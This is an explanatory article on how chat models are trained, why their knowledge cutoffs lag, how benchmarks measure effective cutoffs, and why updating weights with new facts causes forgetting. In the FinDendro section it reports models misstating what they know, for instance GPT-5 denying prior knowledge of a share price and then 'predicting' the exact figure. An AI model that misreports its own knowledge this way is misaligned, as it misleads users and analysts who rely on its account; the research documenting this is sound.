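# Why language models do not know the latest news, and whether corrections made after training last

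## How a chat model is trained and where its knowledge is stored

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chat products that run on such models. A model learns most of its facts from a huge collection of text, which the developer closes months before the product reaches the public. The developer usually publishes the closing date as the model's knowledge cutoff. Training sets numbers inside the model, and these do not change while people use it. A chat model therefore does not learn from its conversations, and it knows nothing of last week's news unless someone supplies it. When users find an error in its answers, the developer can train the model further, change its instructions or connect it to a search engine. How much of the error such a correction removes, and for how long,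 is disputed.

### Tokens, weights and the prediction task

A model's input and output are tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. Instella-MoE, an open model that Liu, Ranjan and colleagues describe in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), has a list of 128,896 tokens. A model's weights are billions of numbers used to calculate, from the text so far, a probability for every token on the list. To write an answer, the software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token.

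Before training the weights are random, and so are the predictions. Training means showing the model real text and adjusting the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The measure of error is the next-token loss, or cross-entropy:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here θ is all the weights, x_t is the token at position t, T is the number of tokens in the text, and p_θ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, and the loss rises steeply as the probability nears zero.

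Suppose a page in the collection reads "In November 2021, New York City elected Eric Adams as mayor", and the model, given the words up to "Eric", puts the probability of "Adams" at 0.2 (the probabilities here are invented). The loss at that position is −ln 0.2, about 1.61. The training software works out for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Once the probability of "Adams" has risen to 0.8, the loss there is down to 0.22. The fact that Adams won gets into the weights because it helps to predict pages about New York, without anyone entering it separately. A page containing a false claim changes the weights in the same way.

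### From web pages to a base model

Companies that sell chat models publish little about the text used to train them. Liu and colleagues list GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro among the models whose training data and methods are opaque. One of the fullest public records is for Olmo 3, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025, *Olmo 3*) released the data, code and intermediate versions of models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. The amounts of data will differ in commercial models, but the order of the training stages seems fairly standard. Instella-MoE, released nine months later, went through the same stages.

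In the table, the last three rows give figures for Olmo 3 Instruct, the version for everyday chat.

| Stage | Data for Olmo 3 | What the model mainly gains |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.9 trillion tokens (5.5 trillion for the larger model) | Language and facts about the world |
| Mid-training | 100 billion tokens | Mathematics, code, question answering |
| Long-context extension | 50 billion tokens (100 billion for the larger model) | Use of texts up to 65,536 tokens long |
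| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 2.15 million prompts with answers | The form of a conversation |
| Preference training | 260,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer | Style and quality of whole answers |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 172,000 prompts | Getting right answers more often |

Most of the text collected to train a model is discarded before training. The Olmo team began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, the newest of them from December 2024. Filters for spam, adult sites, garbled text and languages other than English cut that to 38.8 billion, and removing copies and near-copies left 9.7 billion. Classifiers then sorted the pages into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality, making 480 groups. The team took different proportions from each group, dropping the worst pages and repeating the best up to seven times. A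 fact that appears only on a poor page may therefore be removed before training starts, while a fact on a good page may be repeated several times during training. The final mixture is 76 percent web pages, 14 percent academic PDFs, 7 percent code and 0.04 percent text from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in this mixture. The software averages the loss over a large batch of text before each adjustment to the model. For the larger Olmo 3 model, each batch held about 8 million tokens, and pretraining required well over half a million adjustments. This took about 45 days on 512 and later 1,024 graphics processors. Ettinger and colleagues put base-model development at more than 90 percent of their total computing.

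Towards the end, developers switch to a smaller, more selective mixture of text, while still training the model to predict the next token. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that "mid-training" has no standard definition, and uses the term for any phase between pretraining and post-training with an intermediate amount of data. About a third of Olmo 3's mixture was web pages and PDFs. The rest was mathematics, code, questions with answers, and worked reasoning, much of it generated by other language models. This stage raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics tests from 23.5 to 59.8, using less than 2 percent as much text as pretraining.

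However, extra training on a narrow range of material can make a model worse at other things, even at this early point. The team tried a mixture with more mathematics, code and reasoning and no question-and-answer material. The model trained on it scored 60.8 in mathematics, compared with 57.3 for the mixture they finally chose, but 69.6 on multiple-choice questions outside science and engineering, compared with 77.4.

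A final phase of training on long documents raises the length of text the model can handle from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens. Together, these training phases produce the base model.

### From base model to chat model

A base model continues text, and whether the continuation answers a question is largely luck. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continued with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, an executive order, and eventually the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model that the Allen Institute built on that base, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. The base model already contained the fact, and post-training, which means everything that turns a base model into a chat model, added the form of an answer.

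The usual method for training a chat model goes back to InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its GPT-3 model in 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps, for which the team hired 40 contractors. First, the contractors wrote sample answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to reproduce them, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Second, the contractors ranked several outputs for each of another 33,000 prompts from best to worst, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate model that scores how good an answer is. Third, the language model answered some 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning program adjusted the language model's weights to favour answers with higher scores. This last step is called reinforcement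 learning from human feedback, or RLHF, because the reward model was trained on human rankings.

Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should draw only on a supplied text, the rate of invented information fell from 41 to 21 percent. But scores on several public tests of reading and translation got worse. The team reduced this loss by mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning.

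These steps are still used today, but with far more data. InstructGPT had 13,000 sample answers, while Olmo 3 Instruct has over two million, most of them written by other language models. SFT still uses the next-token loss, but *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which reran the previous Olmo recipe, applies it only to the tokens of the assistant's answer. The model predicts the answer from the user's words but does not practise producing those words. Special markers show where each turn begins and ends. When the Olmo team tried these markers in mid-training, the base model started to scatter them through its answers. Its score on a set of school mathematics problems dropped from 49 to 0, mainly because the scoring software could no longer read the results. The SFT data for Olmo 3's reasoning version, from which the chat version starts, also include 290 examples about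 the model's own identity, since a model cannot learn its name from text that people wrote before it existed.

Preference training comes next, and the practice has changed somewhat since InstructGPT. Lambert explains that SFT pushes the model token by token towards one given text, whereas preference training works on whole responses and also shows the model what to avoid. Olmo 3 uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the weights directly from pairs of a better and a worse answer. It uses no reward model and no human raters. In many of the pairs, the better answer came from a model with 32 billion weights and the worse one from a related model with 0.6 billion. In a trial on a reasoning model with 7 billion weights, training on the pairs raised the average test score from 70.3 to 72.9, whereas more SFT on the better answers alone lowered it to 64.5.

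The newest stage uses tests instead of judgements of quality where possible. For a mathematics problem, a program compares the model's result with the known one and returns a reward of 1 or 0; for a programming task, it runs the code. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the update weights each answer by its reward minus the group's average. If two answers out of eight are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, and the update makes the tokens of the right answers more probable. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, there is no difference to learn from, and the Olmo software discards the group. Olmo 3's prompts for this stage cover mathematics, code, instructions with precise constraints, and general chat, where a second language model grades the answers. Little of this material is meant to teach the model new facts.

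Between the end of SFT and the end of reinforcement learning, Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B improved much more at mathematics than at recalling facts. Its score rose from 8.2 to 57.9 percent on the 2025 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, but only from 23.7 to 25.0 percent on PopQA, a set of short factual questions.

*LIMA*, a 2023 paper, held that a model's knowledge and capabilities come "almost entirely" from pretraining and that later training mostly selects a format. Lambert thinks this is wrong about capabilities, because reinforcement learning on a base model can produce long chains of reasoning and large gains on reasoning tests. He also points out that post-training is growing. It accounted for only about 5 percent of the computing used to train DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model of early 2025, and the share has risen since. *LIMA*'s claim seems to hold up better for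 plain facts, at least in Olmo 3. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts 45 billion tokens in the post-training of the Olmo 3 family, less than 1 percent of the 5.93 trillion in pretraining. Much of the post-training data concerns how to solve problems and follow instructions.

Developers test models throughout training. The Olmo team used between 10 and 20 percent of its computing on evaluation while developing its reasoning recipe. It removed training examples that overlapped with test questions, and it asked the candidate models informal questions, which it calls "vibe tests", before choosing which set of weights to publish. The weights of the first 32-billion-parameter reasoning model were final about 56 days after training began. When the team continued the reinforcement learning for another three weeks, it produced a new set of weights,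 named Olmo 3.1.

### Facts in the weights and facts in the context window

In the loss formula, a fact can enter a prediction through the weights, θ, or through the text so far, the tokens x_1 to x_{t−1}. The context window is the text a model can take into account while producing an answer: the user's question, earlier turns of the conversation, the developer's instructions, and any pasted documents.

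If a user asks Olmo 3 "Who won the latest election for mayor of New York City?" and provides no other text, the most probable answer is Eric Adams. The latest of the model's documented web crawls ended in June 2025, so its weights have absorbed many pages about Adams's victory in 2021 and none about the result of the November 2025 election. The wrong answer may well come in the same confident tone as a correct one. If the user pastes a news report of Zohran Mamdani's 2025 victory above the same question, Mamdani's name becomes the likely continuation. The weights are identical in both cases. The model still relies on them for English, the notion of an election and the habit of answering from a passage, but it gets the winner's name from the article.

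Facts in the weights are also less exact than facts in the context window. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* puts Olmo 3's pretraining text at 23.7 terabytes, counting four bytes per token. The larger model's 32 billion weights, at two bytes each, fill 64 gigabytes, several hundred times less. The model has tendencies to continue text in certain ways, not a copy of the text to consult. These tendencies are strong for facts that many pages repeat and weak or missing for facts that few pages mention.

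Ettinger and colleagues tested Olmo 3 Instruct 7B on part of SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions. The model got 3.3 percent right from its weights alone and 79.2 percent with tools that searched the web and placed the results in its context window. SimpleQA's questions were chosen to have answers that do not change over time, so the gap reflects how little a small model retains, and a later cutoff would not have closed it. Extra text does not always help. On a set of questions about scientific papers, Qwen 2.5 7B, a Chinese open model, scored 36.0 from its weights and 29.8 with a tool for searching the literature.

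Answering a question does not change a model's weights. The model computes probabilities for the next token, as it does in training, but it has no known next token to compare them with, so there is no loss to calculate and no step that adjusts the weights. If a user opens a new session and asks about the mayor again without the article, Olmo 3 will answer Adams again, unless the product has a memory feature that puts saved notes into the context window. Conversations can affect the weights of a later model if a developer collects them and trains on them. About 300,000 of the SFT prompts for Olmo 3 Instruct come from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between people and chatbots.

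## What a knowledge cutoff is, and how it differs from what a model knows

Olmo 3 names the wrong mayor of New York because the election took place after its training text ended. The date that text ends is the model's stated knowledge cutoff, which gives little idea of how well the model learned the last months of the data. A model's effective cutoff is the date at which its tested knowledge of events drops, and it is often earlier than the stated one. If a user asks a model for its cutoff, the model generates the answer like any other text, and the answer may be wrong by years. The release date, when the public can first use the model, comes months after the stated cutoff because the developer has to train and test the model once the data is complete.

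OpenAI released its open model GPT-OSS-120B in August 2025 with a stated cutoff in mid-2024. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) found that the model's knowledge of the news dropped off in September 2023. When the researchers asked the model for its cutoff, it answered September 2021, almost four years before its release.

### Stated cutoffs and release dates of current models

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), the model card for one of Google's cheaper models, came out in September 2026 and gives a cutoff of March 2026. The model was therefore about six months behind the news when it appeared. The gap may be much longer in some domains, where knowledge may be "limited to January 2025", according to the card, as in the rest of the Gemini 3 family. The card for an earlier version, *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, gave March 2026 without this warning. *Gemini 3.7 Flash* added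 it.

Google probably trained these models on a main body of text that ended in January 2025, then on newer material in some fields. *Gemini models*, Google's page for software developers, gives January 2025 as the cutoff for Gemini 3 Pro, which was last updated in November 2025. Even a release date can be ambiguous by a couple of weeks. Kavukcuoglu announced Google's next flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) on 30 September, saying it was "rolling out soon", and Google made it generally available on 13 October.

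*LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026), a compilation of developers' figures, lists two cutoffs for each of Anthropic's Claude models. The training data for Claude Sonnet 4.6 runs to January 2026, but its "reliable" cutoff is August 2025. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the training data runs to July 2025 and the reliable cutoff is February 2025. Developers usually publish only one date, which leaves out the gap of about five months between the two. The training data includes some information about those months, but not enough to depend on.

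### Why knowledge thins out before the stated date

People keep writing about an event for years. When the web crawls for Olmo 3 ended in December 2024, Eric Adams's election victory of November 2021 had received three years of coverage, including articles about his budgets, his indictment and every article that mentioned "Mayor Adams" in passing, while an event of November 2024 had received a month. A model therefore trains on far less text about recent events than it would if the developer collected text about the same events a few years later.

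Web collections also contain a great deal of old text, as Cheng, Marone and colleagues showed in *Dated Data* (2024), the paper that introduced the term "effective cutoff". They defined it for one resource at a time, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that the model matches best. To find that version they took the 5,000 most edited Wikipedia pages and collected each page as it stood in every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured the model's perplexity on each month's pages. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the next-token loss, so a model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.2 has a perplexity of 5. The effective cutoff is the month with the lowest perplexity:

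$$m^{*} = \arg\min_{m} \mathrm{PPL}_\theta(D_m)$$

Here D_m is the set of pages as they stood in month m, and PPL_θ is the perplexity of the model with weights θ, averaged after dropping the highest and lowest 2.5 percent of measurements.

The method gave the expected result for Pythia, GPT-J and GPT-Neo, three early open models. Their training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, repeated three times, and their perplexity was lowest for pages as they stood that month. RedPajama, an open model from 2023, was trained on a copy from March 2023, yet its perplexity was lowest for pages as they stood in mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched its training data and found that over 80 percent of the Wikipedia text predated 2023. Most of this came from Common Crawl, whose newer crawls still pick up copies of Wikipedia pages that other sites made years earlier.

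Software that removes duplicates missed pages that differed only in spacing or citation numbering. The Falcon training set excluded wikipedia.org, but copies from other sites got in anyway. Removing duplicates can also make a model more out of date. In a version of Pythia trained without the repeated copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia, older copies from the web had more influence and the effective cutoff moved earlier.

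By contrast, the models' perplexity on New York Times articles, grouped by month of publication, began to rise in early 2020, when the models' web data ended. Unlike a page on a football club or a tax rule, an article about a new event has no older versions competing with it. The lag that Cheng and colleagues found therefore matters most for facts that replace an earlier fact, such as who holds an office.

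A model may answer with an older fact even when it has learned the newer one. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tests this with the 2025 reform that redrew Vietnam's administrative map. For places that the reform absorbed into other units, 12 of the 16 models in one comparison gave only the old map in 89 to 100 percent of their answers. The paper attributes much of this to models defaulting to the old map rather than not knowing the new one, since they may give the new map when the question names the reform. It suggests that the default may arise because more text describes the old map. An estimate of a model's effective cutoff therefore depends partly on how the tester words the questions.

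### How LLMLagBench locates a cutoff

Measuring perplexity requires access to a model's probabilities, which companies seldom provide for their best models. Pęzik and colleagues instead asked models questions about the news and looked for the date at which the answers got worse. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from them. They then chose by hand 1,713 questions that nobody could have answered before the event, about seven for each week. One question was on what date the actor Adan Canto died. They rejected questions about scheduled events, such as the date of the Jewish New Year.

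Each model had to answer briefly or write that it did not know. A second language model, DeepSeek-V3, then scored the answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one, and its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators on a sample of 500 questions. This gives a series of scores y_1 to y_n in order of the events' dates. A standard algorithm called PELT divides the series into segments, choosing the break points τ_1 to τ_m that minimise

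$$\sum_{i=1}^{m+1} C\left(y_{\tau_{i-1}+1}, \dots, y_{\tau_i}\right) + \beta m$$

where τ_0 is 0, τ_{m+1} is n, C measures how much the scores within a segment vary, and β is a penalty for each break. Suppose the scores are 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0 and C is the sum of squared distances from the segment's mean. Treated as one segment, the scores have a mean of 1 and a cost of 6. With a break in the middle the cost falls to zero plus the penalty, so the algorithm inserts the break if β is below 6. The number of breaks need not be fixed in advance, which allows for a model whose knowledge declines in steps.

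The table gives results for five of the 35 models.

| Model | Release | Stated cutoff | Cutoff the model reports | Breaks found by LLMLagBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | August 2024 | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | November 2024 | October 2023 | December 2024 |
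| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | August 2025 | Mid-2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 out of 2 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from the following 22 months and 0.05 on events after that. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the first break may mark the end of an initial round of pretraining, which Anthropic then supplemented with a smaller amount of newer text. But at least a dozen models from nine developers have their first break in the same month, and it seems unlikely that so many companies ended a round of training at the same time. The questions may have become harder from that point, or the web data that all these companies use may contain less about later events.

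A developer can also train a model to decline questions about events after a certain date, and its scores will drop at that date regardless of what its weights contain. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95 percent of the questions about events after its last break. GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32 percent, and its average score on that period was 0.19, so it gave many wrong answers about events that were probably not in its training data.

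The cutoff a model gives for itself is the least dependable of the four dates. Grok 3 gave a date more than a year too early. Like a model's answer about its own name, its answer about its cutoff can come only from post-training, its instructions or text about other models. Text about other models would explain why GPT-OSS-120B, its smaller version and OpenChat 3.5 all gave September 2021. That was the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, whose output is widely quoted on the web.

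### What models know and what they claim to know

A model's claims about which facts it knows are also unreliable. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies these claims in finance, where analysts test forecasting methods on past months. Such a test is invalid if the model has already read what happened, so some analysts ask the model what it knows, or tell it to answer as if it were living at an earlier date. To check whether these precautions work, the team built FinDendro, a set of 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026. It contains 1,353 monthly figures such as inflation and exchange rates, 540 month-end share prices of large companies, and 333 monthly outcomes for the Federal Reserve's interest rate. The correct answer is always the value published at the time, not a later revision.

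Each fact appears in three tasks. In the first, the model chooses the correct value from four options, for instance 3.0, 3.4, 3.2 and 2.8 percent for US inflation in June 2023. In the second, each value appears twice, once with a statement that the model knows it and once with an admission that it is guessing. The team worded this task in two ways, telling the model either to recall the value or to predict it. The third task repeats the prediction version, with an added instruction to assume that today is the last day of the previous month, here 31 May 2023. That makes four prompts for each fact and 8,904 for each model.

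A model could score well on such questions without knowing the answers, so the team added two controls. Many figures change little from month to month, and picking the value closest to last month's would be right for 47 percent of the numerical facts. The team left those facts out of the knowledge score, leaving 1,007 numerical facts. The Federal Reserve kept its rate unchanged in 78 percent of the months, so the score is the average of a model's accuracy on rises, on cuts and on unchanged months, and a model that always answers "unchanged" gets a third. The controlled set has 1,340 facts in total, and random guessing would score about 27 percent.

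The table shows the results for the four main models, in percent. The last two columns compare the prediction question without a date and with a past date.

| Model | Correct on controlled facts | Claims to know, all facts | Correct where it denies knowing | Claims prior knowledge, without → with past date | Accuracy, without → with past date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76 | 38 | 61 | 39 → 1 | 76 → 75 |
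| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54 | 28 | 48 | 37 → 46 | 44 → 43 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 20 | 34 | 33 → 4 | 43 → 44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43 | 48 | 29 | 63 → 0 | 41 → 41 |

GPT-5 knew far more than it claimed to. It got 76 percent of the controlled facts right but claimed to know only 38 percent of all 2,226 facts. The team's figures for how often it denied knowing a fact imply that it claimed to know about 45 percent of the controlled set, which is still far below 76 percent. Its claims were somewhat informative, since it was right on 95 percent of the facts it claimed to know. But within the period it had knowledge of, it was also right on 75 percent of the controlled facts it claimed not to know. Two small Chinese models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, instead claimed to know about 70 percent of the facts but got only 36 or 37 percent right.

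GPT-5's denials may be more reasonable than they look. Choosing the right price from a list of four is easier than producing it unaided, and a model that leans towards one option without being sure of it can reasonably call that a guess. The mismatch was largest for share prices, where GPT-5 chose correctly 59 percent of the time but claimed knowledge 5 percent of the time. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that models might describe their knowledge differently in free text. Whether the answer is called knowledge or a guess hardly matters to an analyst, because it still draws on an outcome in the training data.

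Telling GPT-5 to answer as of a past date almost eliminated its claims of prior knowledge but did not change its accuracy. When the prompt set the date to 31 December 2020, its answer denied prior knowledge of Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then "predicted" 55.51 dollars, the exact price. GPT-5 labelled 99 percent of its answers about months before its effective cutoff as predictions, and 82 percent of those were right. Its accuracy on the same kind of question about months after that cutoff was 39 percent.

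More careful instructions help somewhat. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that were told to ignore everything after a given date. On questions where a later event mattered only as a cause, the models complied in 39–62 percent of cases. When they first had to restate the date and recall relevant facts from before it, the rate rose to 59–70 percent. But asking GPT-4o to reason step by step cut its rate from 51 to 25 percent, perhaps because the reasoning brought up the events it was supposed to ignore.

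In FinDendro, Qian and colleagues also give each model an effective cutoff, defined as the last quarter in which its accuracy stayed more than halfway up from chance to its average on facts from 2015 to 2020. This was the third quarter of 2024 for GPT-5, in line with its stated cutoff of September 2024, and the first quarter of 2023 for GPT-4o, some months before its stated cutoff of October 2023. Meta states a cutoff of December 2023 for Llama 3.3 70B, but the model's accuracy fell to chance on facts after mid-2021, although it still claimed to know figures from as late as early 2023.

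LLMLagBench put the breaks for the same Llama model in February and September 2023, about two years later than FinDendro did. Both results can be right, because thousands of pages report a shooting in New York, but few give the average yen rate for one month, and those few may come from sites that training filters discard. Qian and colleagues tested only US financial figures and asked each question once, so their dates are not limits on everything these models know. A model's effective cutoff varies by subject, and for precise figures it can be years earlier than the date its developer states.

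### Why a model cannot tell today's date from its weights

Someone who uses Gemini 3.8 Flash in December 2026 gets a model whose training data ended at least nine months earlier. The weights stay fixed after release, so they contain no sign that those months have passed. At best, a model could estimate when its training text ended and guess how long ago that was.

A model does not encode the current year consistently. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measured the year that models treat as the present in two ways. In one, the researchers gave base models openings such as "In 1960 there" and compared the probability of a past-tense verb with that of a present or future one. They took the model's present to be the first year for which the past tense was no longer more likely. Across 13 base models, this differed from the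 end of the training data by about ten months on average. The perplexity method from *Dated Data* was off by 2.7 years on the same models, though it was designed to date a model's knowledge of Wikipedia, which can lag well behind the rest of the data.

The team also asked models directly what year it was. Base models gave scattered answers. One small model, OLMo2-1B, gave 2011 on average, with a spread of 15 years across different wordings of the question. After supervised fine-tuning, the model always answered 2023, the most frequent year in the fine-tuning data. To test whether the data caused this, van Adrichem and colleagues added 200 to every year in that data and trained the model again. It then gave the year as 2223.

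Developers therefore usually put the date in the instructions that precede a conversation, as Meta does for its Llama 3 models. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested 351 different years on OLMo2-1B after it was fine-tuned with such a line. The model gave the right year 94.6 percent of the time, but its verb tenses hardly changed, matching the new year in 1.7 percent of cases. Among nine larger or newer models, the best result for verb tense was 53 percent, from Qwen3.5-27B, which gave the correct year every time. The researchers conclude that the stated year is a shallow habit from post-training, while the year implied by verb tense comes from pretraining and is much harder to change.

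A model given the correct date may still use it poorly. In the Vietnamese test, four of the newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, gave only the old map in 6 to 70 percent of answers when they had no date. When their instructions included a date after the reform, the range fell to 0 to 38 percent. The date indicates that time has passed, but it cannot supply events missing from the weights, and models sometimes answer that such events never happened.

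## Why developers do not train models on each day's news

A developer could in principle keep a released model up to date by training it a little further every night on that day's news. The next-token loss works as well on today's newspaper as on old web pages, and one day's news is tiny compared with a pretraining collection. But no major developer has announced that it updates a general chatbot this way. Instead, developers release a new model every few months and rely on web search, which does not change the model's weights, to cover events in between.

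Developers avoid daily training mainly because training on new facts damages a model's old knowledge. The model may also learn to recite a new fact without being able to use it. Early news reports are sometimes false, and developers need to retest the model after every change to its weights. The computing needed to repeat all of pretraining every day would be too expensive, but cost matters much less for a small daily update.

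### How learning one fact damages another

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier knowledge or skills when a model trains on something new. It happens because many facts depend on the same weights, so training on one fact also changes the weights for others.

A toy model with three weights is enough to show the effect (the numbers are invented). It answers questions about mayors with one of two names, Michelle Wu or Zohran Mamdani. One weight counts towards every question about a mayor, and each of the other two counts only when the question mentions its city, Boston or New York. The model adds the two relevant weights to get a score s, which sets the probability of "Mamdani":

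$$P(\text{Mamdani}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}, \qquad s = w_{\text{mayor}} + w_{\text{city}}$$

The rest of the probability goes to "Wu". At the start, the model has learned that Wu is the mayor of Boston. The "mayor" and "Boston" weights are both −1, so Boston scores −2 and Wu gets a probability of 0.88. The "New York" weight is 0, so New York scores −1 from "mayor" alone, and Mamdani gets only 0.27.

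The developer now trains the model on the New York fact alone. The loss depends equally on the "mayor" and "New York" weights, so each training step raises both by the same amount. With a step size of 1, the first step adds 1 − 0.27 = 0.73 to each. After four steps, each has risen by 1.5, and Mamdani's probability for New York is 0.88. But the "mayor" weight also affects the Boston answer, so Wu's probability there has dropped to 0.62. If training continues until Mamdani's probability for New York reaches 0.98, the model names him as the mayor of Boston too.

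| Training | "Mayor" weight | "Boston" weight | "New York" weight | Wu for Boston | Mamdani for New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Four steps on New York alone | 0.5 | −1 | 1.5 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Longer training on New York alone | 1.5 | −1 | 2.5 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| Training on both facts | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The last row shows that three weights can store both facts. Training on New York alone does not find the values that do this, because the loss does not measure errors on Boston. Developers can reduce the damage by mixing old examples into the new material, a method researchers call replay.

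In a large model the damage can be much cruder. In *TFGN*, Ganguli (2026) trained a network with the Llama 3.1 8B design first on prose and then on Python code. Afterwards, the network continued the opening "The history of artificial intelligence began in" with lines of Python.

Some forgetting comes from words that the new text does not contain. Raising the probability of one token lowers that of all the others, so a word that never appears in the new text only becomes less likely. Each push this gives the weights is tiny, but Adam, the standard algorithm for adjusting weights, divides every push by its usual size, so a weight that gets small pushes in one direction moves about as far as one that gets large ones. *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) found that this accounts for a good part of the forgetting when the new text has a different vocabulary. Training a model with 410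 million weights on Korean raised its loss on older kinds of text by 0.66, compared with 0.04 for training on mathematics. Changing one setting of Adam, for the output layer only, removed 39 to 68 percent of the forgetting in seven of eight set-ups, on models with 160 million to 12 billion weights.

This remedy would probably reduce forgetting less for daily news in English, which mostly uses the same words as the older text. When Han and colleagues trained three models on instructions in English, it reduced forgetting by only 6 to 15 percent. Freezing the feed-forward layers, which contain a large part of a model's weights, reduced forgetting by 28 to 45 percent, but the models then learned 4 to 15 percent less of the new material. In this case, some of the weights whose changes cause forgetting are also used to learn new material.

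### An experiment with twenty invented facts

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested a very simple version of daily updating. They added twenty invented facts, one at a time, to Qwen3-4B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A typical fact was "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C". For each fact, they trained a small set of additional weights, called a LoRA adapter, and merged it into the model before moving on, so each new fact went into weights that the earlier ones had already changed.

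The team compared training on repeated statements, where the model saw the same sentence many times in two fixed formats, with training on varied examples, where it saw 24 different texts about the fact. These texts included rewordings, questions with answers, consequences of the fact in a particular situation, and contrasts with what people normally believe.

The test questions did not appear in the training material. Some required the model to state the fact, and others to use it, for instance to work out whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Language models graded the answers by two standards. The strict standard accepted only the right conclusion, in this case that the vessel would melt. The lenient standard also accepted answers that stated the fact without drawing a conclusion.

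After the first fact, models trained on repeated statements scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient grading than under strict grading, so they could often recite a fact that they could not use. With varied examples, the difference was 3 or 4 points. Training eight times longer on the repeated sentence did not consistently improve answers to questions that required using the fact, but varied wording helped even when none of the examples drew a conclusion from the fact.

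After training the model on the twentieth fact, O'Neill and colleagues tested it on the first nineteen. Strict accuracy was 1 percent when the model had learned every fact from repeated statements and 46 percent when it had learned them from varied examples. On a second set of invented facts, strict accuracy was 3 and 37 percent, respectively.

To find out what keeps a model from forgetting an old fact, the team taught it one fact and then ten more, separately varying the kind of training used for the first fact and for the later ten. They repeated this for 24 starting facts. The table shows strict accuracy on the starting fact after all the training, in percent.

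| Training on the starting fact | Later facts from repeated statements | Later facts from varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| Varied examples | 7.8 | 44.2 |

Whether the model retained the starting fact depended on how the team taught it later facts. How they had taught the starting fact itself made no clear difference. So if a developer updated a model daily, training it carefully on Monday's news would not guarantee that it retained that news, because a careless update on Thursday might still erase it.

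The model's weights kept a trace of some facts that it could no longer answer questions about. The team examined 54 cases, each a fact in one of three training runs, in which a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about the fact. They measured the log-probability that the model gave to a sentence stating the fact, and found that a median of 69 percent of the gain from the original training remained. For example, if training had raised a sentence's log-probability from −40 to −10, it would now be about −19. In these cases, 225 of the 327 wrong answers contained material from a later fact, much as the toy model names New York's mayor when asked for Boston's.

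Putting a fact in the context window worked far better than writing it into the weights. Under lenient grading, the unmodified Qwen3-4B got 4 percent of the questions right without the fact and 91 percent with the fact in its prompt. These figures are not directly comparable with the 46 percent above, which comes from strict grading. A fairer comparison uses strictly graded questions that require applying a fact or combining it with other knowledge. After twenty rounds of varied examples, the model got about 46 percent of these right from its weights and 77 percent when the team put the fact back in the prompt.

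The updates also made the model worse at other things. Its average score on 100 unrelated questions, mostly school mathematics and general knowledge, fell from 81.0 to 62.3 percent after twenty rounds of varied examples covering only twenty facts.

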